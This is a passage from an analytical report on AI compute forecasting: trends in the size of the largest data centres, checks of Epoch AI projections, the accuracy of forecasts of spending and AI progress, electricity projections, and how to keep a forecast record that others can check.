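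Compute per megawatt at the record sites has grown about 40 percent a year (the ratio of the two growth rates, 3.3 ÷ 2.3), as operators install newer chips.

The construction plans that Epoch AI knew of in June did not support the compute forecast.

| Date | Largest site expected | Its compute (H100e) | Fitted trend (H100e) |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2026 | Colossus 2 | 1.1 million | 0.9 million |
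| June 2027 | Colossus 2 | 1.1 million | 2.7 million |
| October 2027 | Goodnight (Google) | 2.0 million | 3.8 million |
| November 2027 | QTS Cedar Rapids | 3.5 million | 4.4 million |
| January 2028 | Meta Hyperion | 3.7 million | 5.2 million |

Epoch AI expected no site to be meaningfully larger than Colossus 2 until the second half of 2027. It described the sites opening after that as a return to trend, although Hyperion would still be almost 30 percent below it.

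The power trend looks even less likely to hold. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) puts the largest planned site, Microsoft's Fairwater Wisconsin, at 2,263 MW when it is complete in 2028. For the trend to hold, a larger site would have to open by November 2027. Even the older 13-month doubling time implies about 2,360 MW by then.

Construction plans are a good guide to future compute only about as far ahead as construction takes. Epoch AI says the largest sites go from empty land to operation in under two years, and it includes planned sites only after construction has started. Its data from late 2026 should therefore contain nearly every large site that will open by mid-2027, but may miss some that will open in late 2028. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate New Mexico* projects 5.1 million H100e for the last quarter of 2028, when the trend would be above 14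 million. A gap that far ahead is weaker evidence of a slowdown, because other companies still have time to start building.

### Finding the next limit

A site with 2.7 million H100e would need only about a tenth of the compute sold worldwide in 2026, so total chip supply would not prevent it. With Colossus 2's ratio of compute to power, the site would draw 2.3 GW. At $38 billion per gigawatt, it would cost about $87 billion, which is less than half of Amazon's planned capex for 2026. Epoch AI's case study of Anthropic also suggests that financing is unlikely to be the immediate obstacle to growth.

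Power is a tighter limit, since 2.3 GW is slightly more than any site in the data will have when complete. But newer chips need less power per H100e. Epoch AI's projections for Stargate New Mexico imply about 2,900 H100e per megawatt, and at that ratio 2.7 million H100e would need 0.9 GW. The date of the first site that large therefore depends heavily on when the next generation of chips ships.

Permits and local opposition can stop a project that has chips and money. AIAIAI.FYI's *AI data centers near you* listed eight contested, blocked or canceled projects in November 2026.

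Some limits do not appear in past data at all. In May, Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI and Anthropic used 15 to 20 percent of the world's operating AI compute at the end of 2025. If their compute quadruples each year while the world's triples, their share grows by a third a year:

20% × 1.33^5 = 83% after five years

From then on they could hardly grow faster than the world total. Even with better chips, quadrupling that total every year would require companies to more than double their annual spending each year, from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027. Fourfold annual growth may be a reasonable assumption for next year's forecast but a poor one for 2032.

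### How the June projections turned out

By late November 2026, Epoch AI's newer estimates allowed a first check of its June projections.

| Site | June projection (H100e) | Late November estimate (H100e) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2 | 1.1 million from July 1 | 1,475,000 | Exceeded |
| Stargate Abilene | 1.0 million from November 1 | 1,019,000 | Met, but the date is partly assumed |
| New Carlisle | 820,000 from June 21 | 818,000 | Met |
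| Fairwater Atlanta | 740,000 from June 14 | 769,000 | Met |
| Prometheus | 1.0 million from October 1 | 770,000 | Missed |
| QTS Cedar Rapids | 990,000 from November 15 | Below 769,000 | Missed |

The last figure is based on the fact that Epoch AI does not list the site among the five largest. Abilene's result is less impressive than it looks, because the current figure and the June projection use the same assumed opening date for the last two buildings.

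For Colossus 2, the simple trend was more accurate than the list of sites. The fitted line gives 1.4 million H100e for November 27, when Epoch AI last updated *Colossus 2*, while the June projection was 25 percent too low. Epoch AI had reported in May that SpaceXAI was aiming for about 1.4 million, but the June projection did not include that expansion.

The trend is unlikely to be as accurate for June 2027. Epoch AI expects Colossus 2 to reach 1,531 MW during 2027, which would be about 1.8 million H100e at its current ratio of H100e to megawatts. A reasonable forecast for June is therefore 1.5 to 1.9 million H100e, well below the 2.7 million on the trend line. The main risk to that forecast is that Goodnight opens a few months early.

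Epoch AI notes that delays are more common than early openings, and that its construction timelines give the earliest point at which it expects a site to have reached each milestone. At Abilene, it counted two buildings as running about five weeks before they were. Khazna moved the opening of its Ajman site by more than a year. A forecaster who uses planned dates without adding some delay will usually be too early.

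### Spending forecasts

Forecasts of 2026 capex were too low. IEEE ComSoc published an estimate that the five hyperscalers would spend more than $600 billion, 36 percent more than in 2025. The later analyst consensus was $777 billion, up 87 percent from a slightly different 2025 figure. Extending the earlier growth of 70 percent a year would have given $707 billion, only 9 percent below the consensus.

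The companies also underestimated their own spending. The January guidance of the four largest was 11 to 14 percent below their October guidance. The final quarter could still change these comparisons. Part of the error came from higher memory prices, so an analyst who raises a capex forecast to correct for it should raise the compute forecast by less.

### Forecasts of AI progress

Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored forecasts against 18 months of results. Superforecasters, people with the best records in predicting geopolitical events, expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach $90 billion in combined annualized revenue by the end of 2026, but the companies had reached $100 billion by July. Todd expected models to score 32 percent on FrontierMath, a difficult mathematics benchmark, by the end of 2026, but they reached 94 percent by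 September. AI company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd's median forecast of $225 billion in revenue for frontier companies by the end of the year may also have been too high.

Todd attributes the low forecasts to the same problem of choosing a period. Progress had sped up in 2024, and in early 2025 it was unclear whether the faster rate would last, so Todd often forecast a rate halfway between the old and new ones. The faster rate continued, but growth in chip sales had slowed, so a forecaster who expected capability growth to follow compute growth would have predicted a slowdown.

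Todd chose which forecasts to score and had argued for fast progress before, so other records are a useful comparison. In Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, the median forecast for FrontierMath was 40 percent and the result was 40.7 percent. On OSWorld, a test of simple computer tasks, forecasters expected 60 percent and models reached 72.6 percent. Forecasts for the cybersecurity test Cybench were 20 percentage points too low. These one-year forecasts were much more accurate than the worst ones in Todd's review, but they were also mostly too low.

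The State of AI Report has graded 69 of its own predictions since 2018, with 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses. Its hit rate of 48 percent is hard to interpret without knowing how likely each event seemed beforehand, because forecasters can raise their hit rate by choosing easy questions.

*AI 2027*, an April 2025 scenario describing very rapid AI progress, predicted that the largest AI company would have revenue of $38 billion a year in September 2026. Anthropic's revenue had reached about $65 billion a year by then. Although revenue exceeded the forecast, Todd reports that events overall have moved 70 to 90 percent as fast as in the scenario.

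Critics said the scenario's compute forecast neglected China because its section on chip production barely mentioned the country. A week after publication, Huawei announced its 384-chip system. Defenders replied that the forecast estimated China's compute elsewhere, counting domestic production, smuggling and legal imports, and still found China far behind in 2027. That conclusion has held up so far, since Epoch AI expects Huawei's 2026 output to be about 4 percent of Nvidia's. The criticism is still fair for forecasts beyond 2027, because a production model without Chinese factories cannot show what happens if they expand.

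### Checking construction plans against electricity

Electricity projections provide an independent check on estimates based on chip sales. In November 2026 the International Energy Agency (IEA) projected that data centers would use about 1,000 terawatt-hours in 2030, roughly double the 485 they used in 2025. At that rate, their electricity use would grow 16 percent a year, far more slowly than AI compute, because the total includes ordinary data centers and newer chips do more computing per watt.

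The IEA attributes about three quarters of the increase, or 390 terawatt-hours, to AI facilities. Morales (2026), in *AI data center power demand will double by 2030*, reports that 93 large AI sites have a combined projected capacity of around 50 GW. If they run at 60 to 80 percent of capacity, they would use

50 GW × 8,760 hours × 0.6 to 0.8 = 263 to 350 terawatt-hours a year

which is 70 to 90 percent of the whole AI increase. Some of that capacity may already be in operation. Even so, the projection leaves little room for the thousands of smaller sites, so either builders will finish some of the 93 after 2030 or electricity use will exceed the projection.

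The IEA expects data center delays because planned projects in Texas, Northern Virginia, Denmark and Finland far exceed what the local grids can support, and because chip packaging, memory and power equipment are scarce. BloombergNEF describes similar grid delays in *Powering the Data Center Boom* (2026) and expects data center demand to quadruple by 2035. If the IEA and BloombergNEF projections both start from 2025, they imply almost the same yearly growth.

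BloombergNEF also finds that developers respond to grid delays by planning their own gas plants. When a site's grid connection is late, a forecaster should look for a turbine permit before removing the site from the forecast.

*Key Questions on Energy and AI* (Spencer and Singh) credits IEA staff who model data center demand, so the agency does more than repeat Epoch AI's figures. But forecasts of future sites are likely to share some errors, because they all depend partly on what developers announce.

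The US Energy Information Administration, the government's energy statistics agency, proposed a survey on November 27 that may provide better data. It would collect yearly figures from data centers of 1 MW or more, with about 1,400 respondents, according to Voltgrid News' *EIA Proposes Data Center Energy Survey* (2026). Comments are open until January 26, 2027. If the agency publishes enough detail, outsiders could test satellite estimates against many reported values.

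### Keeping a record that others can check

An entry needs both the date the estimate describes and the date of the version it came from. The estimate of Colossus 2's capacity in November 2026 was either 946 or 1,246 MW, depending on which update an analyst used. Trackers often overwrite old figures, so it helps to save a copy of the data.

The analyst should also give a reason for each change in the record. For example, Epoch AI's lower estimate for Google's first two Omaha buildings was a revision, so the analyst should apply it to the old dates too, or the record will show a decline that never happened.

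Copying a table without reading it can lead to double counting. Epoch AI's June data included an entry called "TEST for cooling quantities" with the same values as Google Omaha. Adding up every entry would have counted about 140,000 H100e twice.

Changes in coverage can create growth as well. Epoch AI's hub contained about 2.5 million H100e when it opened in November 2025 and 5.2 million at the end of March 2026. The estimated world total behind the coverage figures rose from 15 million to 20.2 million. The increase in the hub's total is the product of two factors:

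growth in hub total = growth in world total × growth in coverage

2.08 = 1.35 × 1.54

More than half of the increase came from better coverage. An analyst who reported that AI compute had doubled in under five months would have greatly overstated the growth. To measure real growth, the analyst should compare the same sites at both dates and add any that opened in between. A site that was already running at the first date but was discovered later belongs in both totals.

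Incomplete coverage can distort rankings too. Our World in Data shows that the seven models with the highest estimated training compute come from OpenAI, xAI, Meta and Google. But about half of the notable models have no estimate, including many of the newest leading ones, so readers can infer little about how much compute Anthropic uses from its absence from the top seven.

Our World in Data takes these estimates from Epoch AI, and AIAIAI.FYI takes its map of operating and planned sites from the same group, so agreement among the three is not independent confirmation. Suppose two trackers each have an 80 percent chance of being within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. Averaging them on a log scale narrows that factor to about 1.27 if their errors are independent, but leaves it at 1.4 if one copied the other. The record should include where each tracker got its data.

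Analysts should decide in advance how large a change would alter their conclusion. An analyst using the 3.3-fold growth rate could write down in December 2026 that they will drop it if no site has more than 1.9 million H100e, the bottom of the prediction interval, at the end of June 2027. A 10 percent revision to one site should not affect that decision, because even for record-holding sites, Epoch AI expects only 80 percent of its compute estimates to be within a factor of 1.3 of the true value. If the largest site is estimated at 1.85 million H100e, the analyst should wait for a better estimate before concluding that the trend has ended.
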